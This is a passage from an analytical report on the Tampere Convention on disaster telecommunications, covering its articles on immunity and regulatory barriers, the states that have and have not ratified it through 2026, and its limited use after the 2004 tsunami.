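A state does not have to adopt any of these. The Finnish Government's 1998 bill asking parliament to approve the treaty, *Regeringens proposition till Riksdagen om godkännande av vissa bestämmelser i konventionen*, found no barriers in Finnish law that needed removing. Foreigners could already possess radio transmitters unless the regulator decided otherwise. The regulator could accept foreign permits and had issued its own permits within a few hours for state visits and sports events.

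Article 9 also applies to countries along the route. If the terminals are transferred between planes in a neighbouring state, that state must facilitate their transit when another party asks, but again only as far as its law permits.

The duty to report has no such limit. Each party must tell the coordinator and the other parties what it has done to reduce barriers, which procedures relief organisations can use, and on what conditions. Those organisations could then check the rules before packing their equipment. But a state that has changed nothing has no new measures to report, so a blank entry could mean either that its rules were already liberal, as Finland believed its own were, or that it had left strict ones in place.

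Under paragraph 7, nothing in Article 9 permits anyone to violate national or international law, including customs and export controls. A relief team cannot skip a customs declaration by citing the treaty, and a terminal with restricted encryption may still need an export licence from the country it leaves.

Article 10 preserves the parties' rights and obligations under other agreements, so UN staff keep the immunities they have under the UN's own conventions. The article also leaves common customs rules in place, which mattered to the European states that attached statements about the European Community's powers.

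### Protecting the helpers and their equipment

Article 5 protects foreign people and organisations only if the requesting state has been told about them and has accepted them. A team that turns up uninvited gets nothing from it, and the state need not give immunity to its own nationals, permanent residents or locally based organisations. Those who qualify should receive:

- immunity from arrest, detention and legal process for acts directly related to the assistance;
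- exemption from taxes, duties and other charges, except those normally included in prices;
- immunity from seizure for their equipment and other property.

For example, police should not arrest an accepted technician for switching on the transmitter she was asked to bring, but they could arrest her for stealing from her hotel. She must also obey local law and stay out of the country's domestic affairs.

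A requesting state owes all three protections only "to the extent permitted by its national law". A separate paragraph requires the state to license the equipment promptly or exempt it from licensing, in accordance with domestic law and as far as the state's capabilities allow.

Other duties in Article 5 are firmer. The requesting state must protect the people and equipment that have entered its territory, and it must return the equipment promptly. It must not direct the use of the equipment for purposes unrelated to disasters, so a government fighting rebels could not order the use of borrowed satellite terminals in combat.

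The tax exemption is less clear. The Finnish Government thought it covered only direct taxes on the assistance itself, because it regarded customs duties and indirect taxes as part of the price of goods. The Swedish Government's 2003 bill to approve the treaty, *Internationella konventioner på telekommunikationsområdet om katastrofberedskap m.m*, said the exemption included customs duties. The Swedish reading fits the text better, since Article 5 mentions duties and equipment brought into the country. The disagreement probably mattered little in Finland, which normally charged no duty on equipment imported temporarily for relief work.

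### Why immunity for charities and companies was new

States had long given immunity to each other's diplomats and to the staff of international organisations they created. Article 5 extends it to people who represent neither a state nor such an organisation, such as a charity's volunteer or a satellite company's technician, provided the requesting state accepts them.

On immunity, the ITU's training material describes the Tampere Convention as the first treaty of its kind to cover the staff of non-governmental organisations and other non-state entities. The ITU's annotated text calls it the first treaty to define immunities for anyone other than state representatives. That goes too far, because UN officials already had immunity under a 1946 convention, which Article 5 of the Tampere Convention mentions.

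Finland's bill supports the narrower claim, since it described immunity for private bodies as a departure from international practice. A 1958 Finnish law let the government grant immunities by decree, but officials understood it to cover only intergovernmental organisations, so parliament had to approve Article 5.

Sweden also had to change its immunity law. The law already protected the personnel and equipment that an assisting party supplied after a nuclear or industrial accident. For the Tampere Convention, the government proposed a new paragraph that also named the assisting organisations.

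### What national law can take away

Under the general law of treaties, a state cannot normally excuse a breach by pointing to its own legislation. The qualifying phrases in Articles 5 and 9 change this by limiting what states promised to what their national law allows. If a country's law does not allow the authorities to give a charity worker immunity, they can arrest her without breaking Article 5.

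Even with these phrases, "shall" in Article 9 imposes some obligation if national law allows a minister to waive a radio licence and nothing practical prevents it. A minister who refused for no reason would have difficulty relying on national law, because it permits the waiver. "When possible" gives the government more room, for instance if the licensing office has been destroyed, but the Convention does not say who decides what is possible.

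*Emergency Telecommunication* (2012), from the South Asian Telecommunication Regulators' Council, encouraged governments in the region to join the Tampere Convention. It advised them that they had "the right to provide no immunity" as long as they said so explicitly. That is correct for a state whose law permits no immunity, but Article 5 does not let other states refuse it just by saying so. A state requesting help must say what it has done about immunities, so potential helpers should at least learn what protection they will have.

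### What relief guides get wrong

Article 9 does not ban parties from impeding the use of telecommunications equipment for humanitarian work, although the Logistics Cluster's guide says that a party that has declared an emergency and accepted UN help "cannot impede the use of telecommunications equipment" for this purpose. The Convention's duties also do not depend on a declared emergency or on accepting UN help in general. The guide's next paragraph says that even parties may find reasons to impede or deny access, and sensibly advises agencies to check local restrictions before importing anything.

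Other descriptions leave out the qualifying phrases. The ITU says on its website that regulatory barriers "are waived", although a waiver is only one of the six examples in Article 9. SATRC copied that sentence into its report, but also quoted the opening of Article 9 with both qualifying phrases. Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés published a nearly identical sentence in French. In a November 2005 fact sheet, the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation (IFRC) said that recipient states agree to remove import restrictions and waive licences, but its own background sheet five months later said that parties should reduce barriers.

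In July 2022, slides by the ITU and the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster (ETC), a network of relief organisations that provides shared communications, described the treaty as guaranteeing immunities but listed missing national legislation among its problems. A relief worker who relied on the guarantee could be arrested in a country where no law provides for her immunity.

### Does the soft wording make the treaty empty?

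The objection to the wording is that it requires least of the states with the strictest laws. Finland could promise to reduce barriers because it thought it had none. A country whose law forbids foreign transmitters can make the same promise and keep the ban if changing the law is not "possible". Finland expected to give help more often than it received it, and its relief workers had met such barriers abroad, so it stood to gain mainly from changes in other countries. The treaty does not firmly require those changes.

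The usual defence of the treaty's terms is that governments would not have accepted stronger ones. The ITU's annotated text describes the treaty as a compromise that had to be acceptable to sovereign states "with widely different national legal systems and procedures". The drafting history supports this, since governments themselves added the reference to national law in Article 9.

Sweden could not change the European Community's customs rules alone, and those rules waived duty on goods for some disasters, but not for monitoring hazards or for rebuilding afterwards. In its bill, the Swedish Government cited both qualifying phrases to argue that Sweden could join the convention anyway. If the convention had strictly required states to abolish all such charges, Sweden would have had to stay out, make a reservation or risk breaking either the convention or the Community's rules.

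This reply explains why states joined, but it does not show that joining changed anything at the border or that every weak phrase was necessary. For instance, governments might have accepted a deadline for reporting their import procedures, which would not have required them to change any customs law.

### The same terminals at three borders

Suppose a charity from Switzerland, which is a party to the Convention, sends 20 satellite terminals and two technicians to one of three countries. The first is Sweden, which passed a law implementing the Convention. The second is an imaginary party that did not pass one. The third is Nepal, which signed the Convention in 1999 but has not ratified it. In the first two cases, the government has asked for the help and accepted the charity.

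| | Sweden | Party without an implementing law | Nepal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians' immunity | Granted by Swedish law | Only if another national law allows it | None under the Convention |
| Seizure of terminals | Barred by Swedish law | Barred only if another national law bars it | No protection under the Convention |
| Import duty | Waived for some disaster work under a Community regulation of 1983, as it stood in 2003 | Ordinary rules, unless officials can waive them | Ordinary rules or a special exemption |
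| Radio licence | Quick licence or exemption under domestic rules | The same promise, but officials may lack a fast procedure | The regulator decides |
| Return of terminals | Required by the Convention | Required by the Convention | Depends on other rules or agreements |

Sweden amended its law in 2004 and ratified the Convention that September, according to the foreign ministry's edition of the treaty (Utrikesdepartementet, *Tammerforskonventionen om tillhandahållande av telekommunikationsresurser för katastrofberedskap och hjälpinsatser*, 2007). The amendment, as proposed in the bill, gives helpers the immunities "to the extent" stated in the Convention. Its obvious purpose was to make the full list of protections available in Sweden, although the wording looks circular because the Convention refers back to national law. A Swedish police officer or judge can therefore find the protections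 in a Swedish statute. The amendment does not cover radio licences, so a charity still needs to follow the licensing rules.

Finland instead approved certain provisions of the Convention by an act and brought them into force by presidential decree, according to Finlex's *Suomen säädöskokoelman sopimussarja* (2005), the official Finnish treaty series.

In the hypothetical state party, customs officers may have no authority to treat the terminals differently from other imports. According to an ITU training module, officials cannot ease the import of such equipment unless national law instructs and authorises them to. Even in a country where courts apply ratified treaties directly, the charity would gain little from Articles 5 and 9, because both refer the court back to national law. Its best hope would be a minister willing to use an existing emergency power.

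Without one, the wait may be long. Roberts and Mohammed (2017), in *Trade Issues Affecting Disaster Response*, a working paper for the World Trade Organization, cite World Bank data on ordinary commercial imports. Border procedures took more than 100 working hours in 35 of the 189 economies surveyed, and more than 200 in 12. The data do not cover relief shipments, but they suggest how long terminals could be delayed if customs officers treat them as ordinary cargo.

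The Convention does not require Nepal to help the charity, but Nepal can still let the terminals in. The ITU deployed satellite equipment there after the 2015 earthquake. UN agencies can normally import goods duty-free because they have legal immunities, as Roberts and Mohammed note, but a Swiss charity does not have these and would probably need a special exemption. Customs treaties may help in some countries. The ITU mentions the Istanbul Convention, an agreement on temporary imports that can cover radio equipment for disaster relief. A country that has not joined the Tampere Convention but wants the terminals and has a flexible customs law could admit them faster than a member country with a rigid one.

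### When states disagree

If the imaginary party kept the terminals after the operation, it would break its firm duty to return them. The charity could not itself bring a claim under the Convention, but Article 11 would allow Switzerland to take up the charity's case unless an agreement between them ruled this out.

Switzerland would first declare the dispute in writing and send a copy to the depositary. The two states must then consult. If they have not settled the matter after six months, they may ask another state or an organisation to provide its good offices, which means helping them negotiate without deciding the case. If neither asks, or if another six months pass without a settlement, either state may request binding arbitration. It may instead go to the International Court of Justice, but only if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction over such disputes. If the states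 pursue both routes, the court has priority.

The charity could therefore wait a year before its case reached an arbitrator or judge. The Convention also sets no method for choosing the arbitrators, which could cause further delay. The procedure might still be useful for recovering expensive equipment or settling a bill.

A state may also opt out of arbitration, the court or both when it joins. Venezuela rejected both, according to the ITU's annotated text, and the ITU and ETC slides reproduce a similar reservation by Colombia. A dispute with either country would therefore have to be settled by negotiation unless that country agreed to another method.

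Neither the annotated text of 2007 nor the slides of 2022 mention a dispute under Article 11. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, since neither document was meant to list disputes. The depositary's files would be the place to check, because any state that formally declares a dispute must send the depositary a copy of the declaration.

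## Who joined and who stayed out, 1998 to 2026

The Tampere Convention binds 50 states, or about 26% of the UN's 193 members. Another 31 states have signed it without ratifying, and 112 have done neither. These figures come from the signature and ratification dates in the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation*. Saudi Arabia was the latest state to join, acceding on 3 June 2025.

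| Date | States parties | Latest to join |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 | 4 | India |
| End of 2004 | 30 | Lithuania |
| May 2006 | 35 | Spain |
| End of 2014 | 48 | Albania |
| July 2022 | 49 | Cabo Verde |
| August 2026 | 50 | Saudi Arabia |

Thirty states joined from 1999 to 2004, eleven of them in 2003, when the signing period ended. Lithuania was the thirtieth, on 9 December 2004, so the treaty entered into force 30 days later, on 8 January 2005. Eighteen more states joined over the next ten years, and only two have joined since.

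Several official accounts contain errors about the Convention's membership. On its web page about the treaty that came out of the 1998 conference, ICET-98, the ITU says that the Convention came into force "following the ratification by 49 countries", but the true number is 30. SATRC (2012), from the South Asian regulators' council, has almost the same sentence with the correct number, so the ITU probably updated the figure in an old sentence as more states joined. SATRC wrongly counts Pakistan as the 43rd member, when it was the 40th. *Tampere Convention Ratification and Implementation*, a set of slides by the ITU official Zavazava, lists Guinea twice and omits Belgium, so its total of 48 is still correct.

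The number of early signatures is also uncertain. According to the ITU's annotated text, 33 states signed on the day of adoption, but the Dutch list dates only 23 signatures to that day and 32 to all of 1998. The Dutch list is preferable because it names each state. Both sources give a final total of 60 signatories, which excludes the United Kingdom, a party by definitive signature.

### Who is missing

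The 31 states that signed but never ratified include the United States, Russia, Germany, Italy and Brazil. They also include poorer countries that have needed foreign relief, such as Haiti, Nepal, Honduras, Sudan and Madagascar. The last signatory to ratify was Burundi, in January 2013, more than 14 years after it signed. The three states that have joined since then did so by accession, having never signed.

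China, Japan, Indonesia, Bangladesh, the Philippines, Mexico, Iran, Türkiye, Myanmar and Australia have neither signed nor acceded. India and Pakistan are parties, as are several small island states exposed to storms or eruptions, including Dominica, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Tonga.

There is no agreed list of the most disaster-hit countries, and the ranking depends on whether one counts deaths, damage or people affected. As a rough check, the next table lists seven of the deadliest earthquakes, tsunamis and cyclones since 2004, with the treaty status of the country that lost the most people in each.

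| Disaster | Worst-hit country | Position at the time | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | Indonesia | Not signed | Not signed |
| Kashmir earthquake, 2005 | Pakistan | Not signed | Party since 2009 |
| Cyclone Nargis, 2008 | Myanmar | Not signed | Not signed |
| Sichuan earthquake, 2008 | China | Not signed | Not signed |
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | Haiti | Signed only | Signed only |
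| Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami, 2011 | Japan | Not signed | Not signed |
| Earthquakes of February 2023 | Türkiye | Not signed | Not signed |

None of the seven countries was a party when its disaster struck, so the treaty's procedure was not available to the governments that lost the most people in these disasters. Only Pakistan has joined since. The sample is small and leaves out droughts, heatwaves and most floods, so it cannot show that disaster-prone countries avoid the treaty.

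Low membership also limits the states that have joined, because they can send requests under the treaty only to each other. Only about 7% of the possible pairs of UN members consist of two states that have joined. Kenya, for example, can use the procedure to ask France for satellite terminals, but not Germany or Japan, though they may send them anyway.

### The dispute over the European Community's powers

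Ireland is one of the few countries whose reason for waiting is on record. The government said in a parliamentary answer on 3 October 2000, quoted in the ITU's annotated text, that a working group of the EU's Council was discussing the Convention. The European Commission wanted to amend the treaty so that the European Community, the part of the EU with customs powers, could become a party. Ireland intended to wait for the outcome before dealing with ratification.

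The Commission's proposal addressed a real legal problem, since member states such as Sweden could not change the Community's customs rules alone. But the Convention had not yet entered into force, so its amendment procedure did not apply, and any change would have required reconvening the 1998 conference.

After January 2005 a party could have proposed the amendment in the ordinary way, but it would still have been difficult to bring into effect. Two-thirds of all parties, or 24 of the 35 in May 2006, would have had to approve it. It would then have become a separate protocol, which, like the Convention, needed 30 states to join before it took effect. That meant 30 of the 35 parties in 2006, most of which were outside the EU and had little to gain from it.

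The UN's Treaty Section complicated matters further in March 2006 by saying that nobody disputed the Community's right to negotiate for its members, but that its right to consent to a treaty and vote on their behalf was "more delicate" and had led to long correspondence. By 2007 this amendment was still the only one anyone had considered since the Convention's adoption. The annotated text advised against starting work on amendments without also promoting the treaty, because states might see an additional protocol as another obstacle to joining. The Community never became a party.

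Some European governments attached a sentence to their ratification. Denmark declared that where parts of the Convention fell within the European Community's responsibility, it would have to implement them through the Community's procedures. Sweden, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Luxembourg used nearly the same words. Some governments called the sentence a declaration and others a reservation, but it mainly explained who would carry out the customs promises.

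Spain went further, saying that it could not implement the provisions concerned unless the Community joined. Read literally, this means Spain has never been able to apply them. Montenegro's version, from 2010, begins by saying that the Convention "shall not apply to" something, but moves to the Danish sentence without naming any provision. Montenegro was not a member of the EU, and the Community had ceased to exist the year before.

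These seven statements make up most of the reservations and declarations on the Dutch list, which shows ten parties with at least one. One of the other three parties, Saudi Arabia, opted out of compulsory dispute settlement in 2025, as Venezuela and Colombia had before it. No state has made a reservation specifically about immunity, payment or the return of equipment.

The dispute clearly delayed European membership. In a speech to the General Assembly in October 2001, the EU urged all UN members to sign and ratify the Convention, although only two of its own 15 members, Finland and the Netherlands, had done so. Eight of the others joined between 2003 and 2012. Ireland acceded in August 2007 without getting the amendment it had been waiting for.

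This problem does not explain well why some states are still outside. Sixteen of the EU's 27 current members (59%) are parties, compared with about 20% of other UN members. Finland and the Netherlands joined without any statement about the Community, and Germany, Italy or Poland could have copied the one Denmark made. The problem also does not apply to the United States, Brazil or Japan.

The EU has since been involved from an early stage in work on a broader disaster treaty. The Council of the EU says the bloc has contributed since 2011 to draft articles on protecting people in disasters, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The EU proposed changes to the articles in December 2025. Governments are due to conclude the treaty by the end of 2027.

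### Testing the other explanations

The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *Tampere Convention Ratification and Implementation* (2022), a set of slides produced with the ITU, lists challenges facing the Convention, including lack of awareness of its benefits, long ratification procedures and weak coordination within governments. The slides do not quote any government or give an example.

Lack of awareness may explain why some of the 112 states that never signed have not considered joining. It is a less convincing explanation for the 31 signatories, since a minister or diplomat from each once signed the text. Their officials may have forgotten it, though, as the most recent of those signatures was in June 2003.

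In April 2012, South Asian telecommunications regulators meeting in Kathmandu adopted a SATRC report that went through the treaty article by article, recommended that all SATRC members join, and attached the ITU's leaflet on how to ratify. India, Sri Lanka and Pakistan were already parties. No other country in the region has joined in the 14 years since, including Nepal, which hosted the meeting. But regulators cannot ratify a treaty themselves, so the report may never have reached the people who could.

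**Long procedures** account for some delay. France's parliamentary committees reported on the treaty in 2007, but France did not accede until August 2009. Uruguay took almost nine years from signature to ratification. These cases were not typical. By the Dutch dates, the 29 signatories that later ratified took a median of about two years, and 23 took less than five. The other 31 signatories have not ratified after at least 23 years. Even a slow parliament could have finished in that time, so most of their governments have probably stopped pursuing ratification or never started.

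**No ministry in charge** is a harder explanation to test, but it fits the treaty well. Radio licences, customs duties, visas and immunities usually belong to different ministries, and each must agree before a government can ratify. The ITU mostly deals with telecommunications ministries and regulators. According to its January 2007 leaflet, a head of state or government or a foreign minister can sign a treaty, but anyone else needs written authority from one of them. A telecommunications minister who wants the country to join must therefore persuade colleagues who have other priorities. No government is known to have given this as its reason for staying out.

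The idea that **fear of obligations** kept states out has little support, because the main duties already give way to national law. If governments had still been worried, some of the 50 parties would probably have entered reservations to Article 5 or Article 9, but none has, apart from the statements about the Community. Governments with stronger fears may have stayed out altogether, and they would not appear in the list of reservations.

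States may also stay out because joining brings too little benefit to justify the effort. The slides do not mention this explanation, but SATRC's report lends it some support. The plan for the report included a summary of the benefits that members had gained, but the report says only that these "include all the points mentioned in preceding sections". Those sections describe the treaty's provisions, not anything that had happened in India, Pakistan or Sri Lanka. A state outside the treaty can still receive help, as Nepal did after its 2015 earthquake. A foreign ministry with other treaties waiting for parliament has little reason to put this one first.

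This would fit the United States, too. It signed on 17 November 1998, but neither the ITU nor the cluster says why it has not ratified. It sends far more disaster relief than it receives and might want easier entry for its own teams, as Finland did. But it can usually negotiate their entry directly with the host government. Joining a treaty also normally requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which is a lot of effort for a modest gain. This is only an inference, and a statement by the State Department or the Senate could overturn it.

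### The ITU's campaign for ratification

The ITU's members have repeatedly encouraged each other to join. In 2006 their Plenipotentiary Conference revised Resolution 36, on telecommunications in humanitarian assistance, to invite member states to work towards accession "as a matter of priority". It also urged existing parties to take all practical steps to apply the treaty. A development conference the same year asked the ITU's development bureau to help governments do so, and the leaflet followed within months.

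The ITU later promoted the convention by citing Resolution 136, on the use of telecommunications for humanitarian purposes, alongside Resolution 36. Zavazava cited the 2014 versions of both and said that more countries "in various regions" were working on ratification. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster repeated that sentence in July 2022, when only Cabo Verde had joined since Zavazava's statement.

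There is no sign that the campaign sped up ratification. Five states joined in 2005 and 2006, before it could have had much effect. Thirteen joined in the eight years from 2007 to 2014, a slower rate, and several of these were EU members with their own reasons for waiting. The number might have been lower without the campaign, but a resolution of this kind does not commit anyone, and many of the governments that agreed to the invitation in 2006 have not joined themselves.

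At the ITU's 2025 development conference in Baku, member states adopted a statement on safeguarding public telecommunications for humanitarian services during armed conflicts and disasters. The Convention's drafters had avoided the subject of armed conflict in 1998. In *Efforts to Safeguard Humanitarian Telecommunications in Conflicts and Disasters* (2026), the ITU Secretary-General cites the Convention as an existing legal framework but does not ask states to join it. The report refers to Resolution 136, as revised in 2022, but not to Resolution 36. The Secretary-General also asks member states to fund or lend a coordination officer for the new safeguarding work.

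A second document before the ITU's Council, ITU (2026), cites the same version of Resolution 136, so that version was still current before the next Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha in November 2026. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that 179 member states took part and agreed to support emergency systems "for all hazards" and to identify urgent connectivity needs for humanitarian assistance. The article does not mention the Tampere Convention or either resolution, so it does not show whether the conference changed the invitation to join.

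## The first test and the first review, 2004 to 2007

The Indian Ocean tsunami reached Sri Lanka at 8.35 on the morning of 26 December 2004, thirteen days before the Tampere Convention entered into force. The tsunami killed more than 35,000 people in Sri Lanka and displaced about 850,000. Sri Lanka had already ratified the treaty, so it became bound on 8 January 2005, at the height of the relief operation. Indonesia, which lost the most people, had not signed. Until the treaty took effect, governments had only an appeal from the UN General Assembly to make relief communications equipment easier to use, as far as their own laws allowed.

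### Radios and satellite terminals in Sri Lanka

The main evidence on Sri Lanka is a Red Cross case study, *Legal issues from the international response to the tsunami in Sri Lanka* (Hewitt, 2006). The IFRC commissioned and edited the study, which Hewitt wrote as a student at the Australian National University. It draws on interviews, field visits, documents and a workshop held in Colombo on 25 November 2005. Several of the interviews date from October and November 2005, ten months or more after the tsunami. The study describes the obstacles that relief organisations met, but it does not list the communications equipment that arrived or record how much of it customs held.

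A relief organisation that wanted to import radios had to apply to the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission, which passed the request to the Ministry of Public Security, Law and Order for approval. The application had to state the frequencies and the planned location. For a VSAT, a small satellite dish that can connect a field office to telephone and internet services, the organisation also needed approval from the Ministry of Defence and then a second permission from the regulator to switch it on. Customs waived duty only on equipment imported temporarily.

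One prominent international organisation, which Hewitt does not name, had great difficulty importing its radios and getting frequencies and permits for them, even though an agreement with the government already granted it various exemptions. Many of the places where it worked were remote and volatile, with little or no mobile coverage, so the lack of radios potentially put its staff at risk. The government replied that many of these areas were affected by its conflict with the Tamil Tigers, and that it considered the radios military-grade and a possible threat to its forces.

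Import duty was a smaller obstacle at first. Sri Lankan law let a minister exempt goods from duty in the public interest, and relief goods initially entered free of tax. But some organisations reportedly labelled technical equipment as essential relief goods to get the exemption, and officials in Colombo said they had found grenades and heroin hidden among food aid. The government tightened its rules in spring 2005. Long-established charities could often negotiate concessions, but smaller and newer ones struggled to.

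Hewitt's interviews revealed a lack of awareness of the Convention. The finance ministry and customs issued instructions on duty-free relief goods in March and May 2005, when the treaty already bound Sri Lanka, but the instructions did not mention it. This omission is better evidence than the interviews because it does not depend on anyone's memory. It also helps explain why the treaty made no visible difference at the border, since customs officers were following these instructions.

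Hewitt credits the government with some steps in keeping with the Convention, such as briefings for relief agencies. The briefings were general coordination meetings, and nothing suggests that the treaty prompted them.

Citing the Convention probably would not have got the radios released. The organisation's own agreement with the government had not been enough, and a defence ministry that objected on security grounds could probably have relied on the qualifying phrases in Article 9. The treaty might have helped more with the VSAT procedure, since nothing in it prevented Sri Lanka from combining four approvals into one.

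### Why Indonesia is a poor comparison

There is too little evidence for a comparison with Indonesia, which might have shown whether membership made any difference. IFRC's *Law and legal issues in international disaster response* (2007), a desk study of relief law, reports that customs backlogs in both countries held up hundreds of containers until the tents, blankets and body bags inside were no longer needed. More than 400 containers were reportedly still in Indonesian customs in January 2006. Indonesia at first let relief agencies import vehicles without duty or standard clearance, but soon ended the concession. These examples concern general cargo and vehicles, so they do not show how Indonesian officials treated radios or satellite terminals.

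Even with better records, the comparison would be difficult. In both countries the tsunami hit areas with long-running armed conflicts, which gave the authorities a reason to control transmitters whether or not they had joined the treaty. Sri Lanka's membership also had no legal effect in the first thirteen days, when rescue teams most needed their equipment.

### What the Red Cross found elsewhere

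The IFRC's desk study covered more than the tsunami. It drew on interviews, regional meetings, more than two dozen case studies, a database of several hundred legal instruments, and a survey that began in January 2006. The survey went to governments, Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, UN agencies, charities and companies, and received 118 usable replies.

| Problem encountered | All respondents | Headquarters of UN agencies and charities |
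|---|---|---|
| Importing telecommunications equipment | 44% | 70% |
| Using it once in the country | 40% | 83% |
| Importing vehicles | 42% | 82% |
| Importing medicines | 42% | 56% |

By this measure, telecommunications equipment caused about as much trouble as vehicles or medicines. But it caused customs problems more often than any other type of goods. Among all respondents, 23% said they had these problems frequently or always, as did 40% of headquarters.

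The percentages are only a rough guide. European governments dominated the official replies, and many of the governments and Red Cross societies most active in foreign relief did not answer. The IFRC thought its figures for these two groups probably understated the problem. The headquarters percentages are based on replies from only 36 UN agencies and charities, including their regional and field offices. Another passage in the study gives slightly different figures for difficulties in using the equipment, 37% and 82%.

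According to the case studies, customs in Mozambique held radio equipment for months in 2002 after the IFRC had imported it to prepare for expected floods. After the 2005 earthquake in Pakistan, customs significantly delayed satellite terminals, but the existing mobile networks largely made up for their absence. Charities in Mali had great difficulty getting radio frequencies.

Some governments wanted agencies to buy radios locally, as CARE advised its own staff to do where possible. Hugh Peterken, the IFRC's head of information systems, objected that even a single manufacturer sold different products in different regions, so his technicians might not know the local version or have the equipment to configure it.

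Exporting countries can also delay equipment. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses, members restrict the export of some telecommunications equipment and software. These restrictions had kept some charities and Red Cross societies from using the best equipment for their work, although exporting governments made exceptions for certain disasters. The Tampere Convention would not have removed this obstacle, because it leaves export controls in place.

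According to the desk study, Sri Lanka should have been the Convention's first "field test", but the IFRC's case study had found no evidence that the government or the relief agencies took the treaty into account. A case study could miss a telephone call or a letter, so someone may have used the treaty, but it probably did not play a large part in the operation.

In the survey, however, 25% of the relief organisations that answered the question said they had used the Convention. That is at most about 22 organisations, and the summary of the results does not record what they meant by "used". They could not have made a request under the treaty, because only states can. Some may have cited it to a customs officer or mentioned it in a training course.

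Other answers suggest that respondents understood "use" loosely. For instance, 46% of those asked said they had used a draft model agreement on relief published by the International Law Association in 1982, even though the study concluded that few practitioners were fully aware of the international rules. The 25% therefore does not show how often the Convention helped anyone.

The IFRC advised governments to consider ratifying the Convention, which then had 37 parties, but it mainly recommended that states adopt new guidelines and use them to review their own disaster laws. Only 38% of respondents said their country's disaster laws or policies set out how to request and accept foreign help. Because the Convention's main commitments depend on national law, more ratifications alone would not have put those procedures in place.

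### The Tampere conference of June 2006

Eighteen months after the tsunami, Finland hosted the International Conference on Emergency Communications in Tampere on 19 and 20 June 2006. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland pledges a million euros for the UN’s emergency telecommunications* (2006) describes it as a continuation of the 1998 conference and gives the number of experts as 150, from more than 30 countries. The experts could discuss the Convention but not change it, because the conference was not a formal meeting of the treaty's parties.

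The ITU's annotated text, written as a background paper for the conference, gives some idea of the agenda. Its first edition commented on seven articles that the organisers expected the experts to consider, including those on coordination, the inventory, amendments and reservations. It did not cover Article 9, the central article on regulatory barriers. The 2007 edition added comments on that article, but only about radio frequencies. Neither edition mentions the tsunami. Hewitt's study of Sri Lanka came out in July 2006, a month too late for the conference.

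The annotated text quotes one conclusion from the conference's final statement, that governments should be encouraged to adopt frequency plans based on international and regional recommendations so that relief teams could coordinate their use of radios in disasters. This addressed a problem that the treaty's drafters had deliberately left out, but it only recommended that governments follow other recommendations. It would not have helped the organisation in Sri Lanka, whose difficulties began with import clearance and the government's security concerns.

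The conference also brought a pledge of one million euros from Finland for a project to develop emergency telecommunications at OCHA, which by then worked with the World Food Programme and UNICEF in a new telecommunications "cluster". The announcement does not say that any of the money was for the treaty's lists or model agreements.

After the conference, the ITU tried to reach the officials who could bring the treaty into national law. ITU (2007) describes a meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 31 May to 1 June 2007, which all the Central African countries attended. The meeting focused on ratifying and implementing the Convention and offered legal advice to officials from several ministries, including foreign ministries.

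### The inventory and the list of contacts

According to the ITU's annotated text, the inventory under Article 8 was still unfinished in 2007, despite repeated attempts to add telecommunications resources to OCHA's Central Register of Disaster Management Capacities.

The delay is unsurprising, because such an inventory goes out of date whenever someone lends, sells or breaks a satellite terminal, and OCHA would have depended on governments and companies to report each change.

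The experts proposed keeping only the national contacts and perhaps adding them to the register, which implies that the register still lacked them in 2007, more than two years after the treaty took effect. OCHA may have kept them separately. If it did not, a government that received a request would have had no central list to check whether the sender had authority to make it.

The annotated text suggests that states could amend the treaty to drop the inventory. An amendment seems unnecessary because submitting details of resources is already optional. OCHA could have concentrated on the contacts and accepted whatever other information arrived.

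The Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications (WGET) might have been expected to press for this, since its revised terms of reference put promoting and implementing the Convention first among its objectives (WGET 2003). But by June 2010 its private-sector members were planning a database of their own. According to the minutes of a meeting in Panama (WGET 2010), it would include a contact person for each company, the services and staff on offer, which of them would be donated, and how quickly each could arrive.

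This would have been more useful in an emergency than a bare list of equipment, since a relief coordinator needs to know when a terminal can arrive and who will pay for it. It overlapped with much of the treaty's inventory, but the minutes of the discussion do not mention Article 8. The companies had a practical reason to act on their own, because they wanted the UN to see them as a coherent group.

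It is unclear whether OCHA keeps either of the treaty's lists today. A state party could easily check on the list of authorities, because the coordinator is supposed to send it a copy.

### The model agreements

The coordinator was also responsible for preparing model agreements on cooperation and payment, which states could adapt instead of negotiating from scratch. According to the IFRC, OCHA's predecessor and the World Customs Organization had produced a model customs agreement in 1996, before the Convention, for relief goods and the possessions of relief staff. That model did not cover payment for telecommunications, but it could have served as a starting point.

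It is also unclear whether the coordinator ever wrote the two models. The best clue is from April 2012, when the South Asian regulators' council, SATRC, recommended that its members ask the coordinator to help them develop one model for a regional agreement and another for payment. The payment model would list the equipment and services that carried a charge, with approximate rates. SATRC wanted those rates to be no higher than cost, or zero where countries agreed to help each other on the same terms.

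The regulators asked for help with these documents, so they presumably did not know of finished versions. They may have overlooked existing ones, since their report contains other mistakes about the treaty. But a model agreement they could not find while studying the Convention article by article would have been of little use to a ministry looking for one after an earthquake.

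## Relief communications since 2005 and the treaty's rare use

While little was done with the treaty's inventory and model agreements, relief organisations built other ways to bring communications into disaster areas. The main one is the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster (ETC), which dates from 2005. The ITU, charities, satellite companies and governments also send equipment, often through the cluster. They mostly rely on UN immunities, agreements with the host government or its ordinary import rules. No request expressly under the Tampere Convention has come to light, although OCHA's files may contain one.

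### Who brings the equipment

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, leads the cluster. According to the WFP's web page *Emergency Telecommunications Cluster*, the 29 partners are on hand within 48 hours and respond to up to ten emergencies a year. In July 2022 the cluster counted more than 40 operations since 2005, an average of two to three new ones a year. The figure of ten probably includes operations that continue from one year to the next.

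The cluster sets up shared internet connections and, where staff safety requires it, radio networks. A small charity can register for a connection instead of importing its own satellite dish, so fewer organisations have to deal with customs and the radio regulator.

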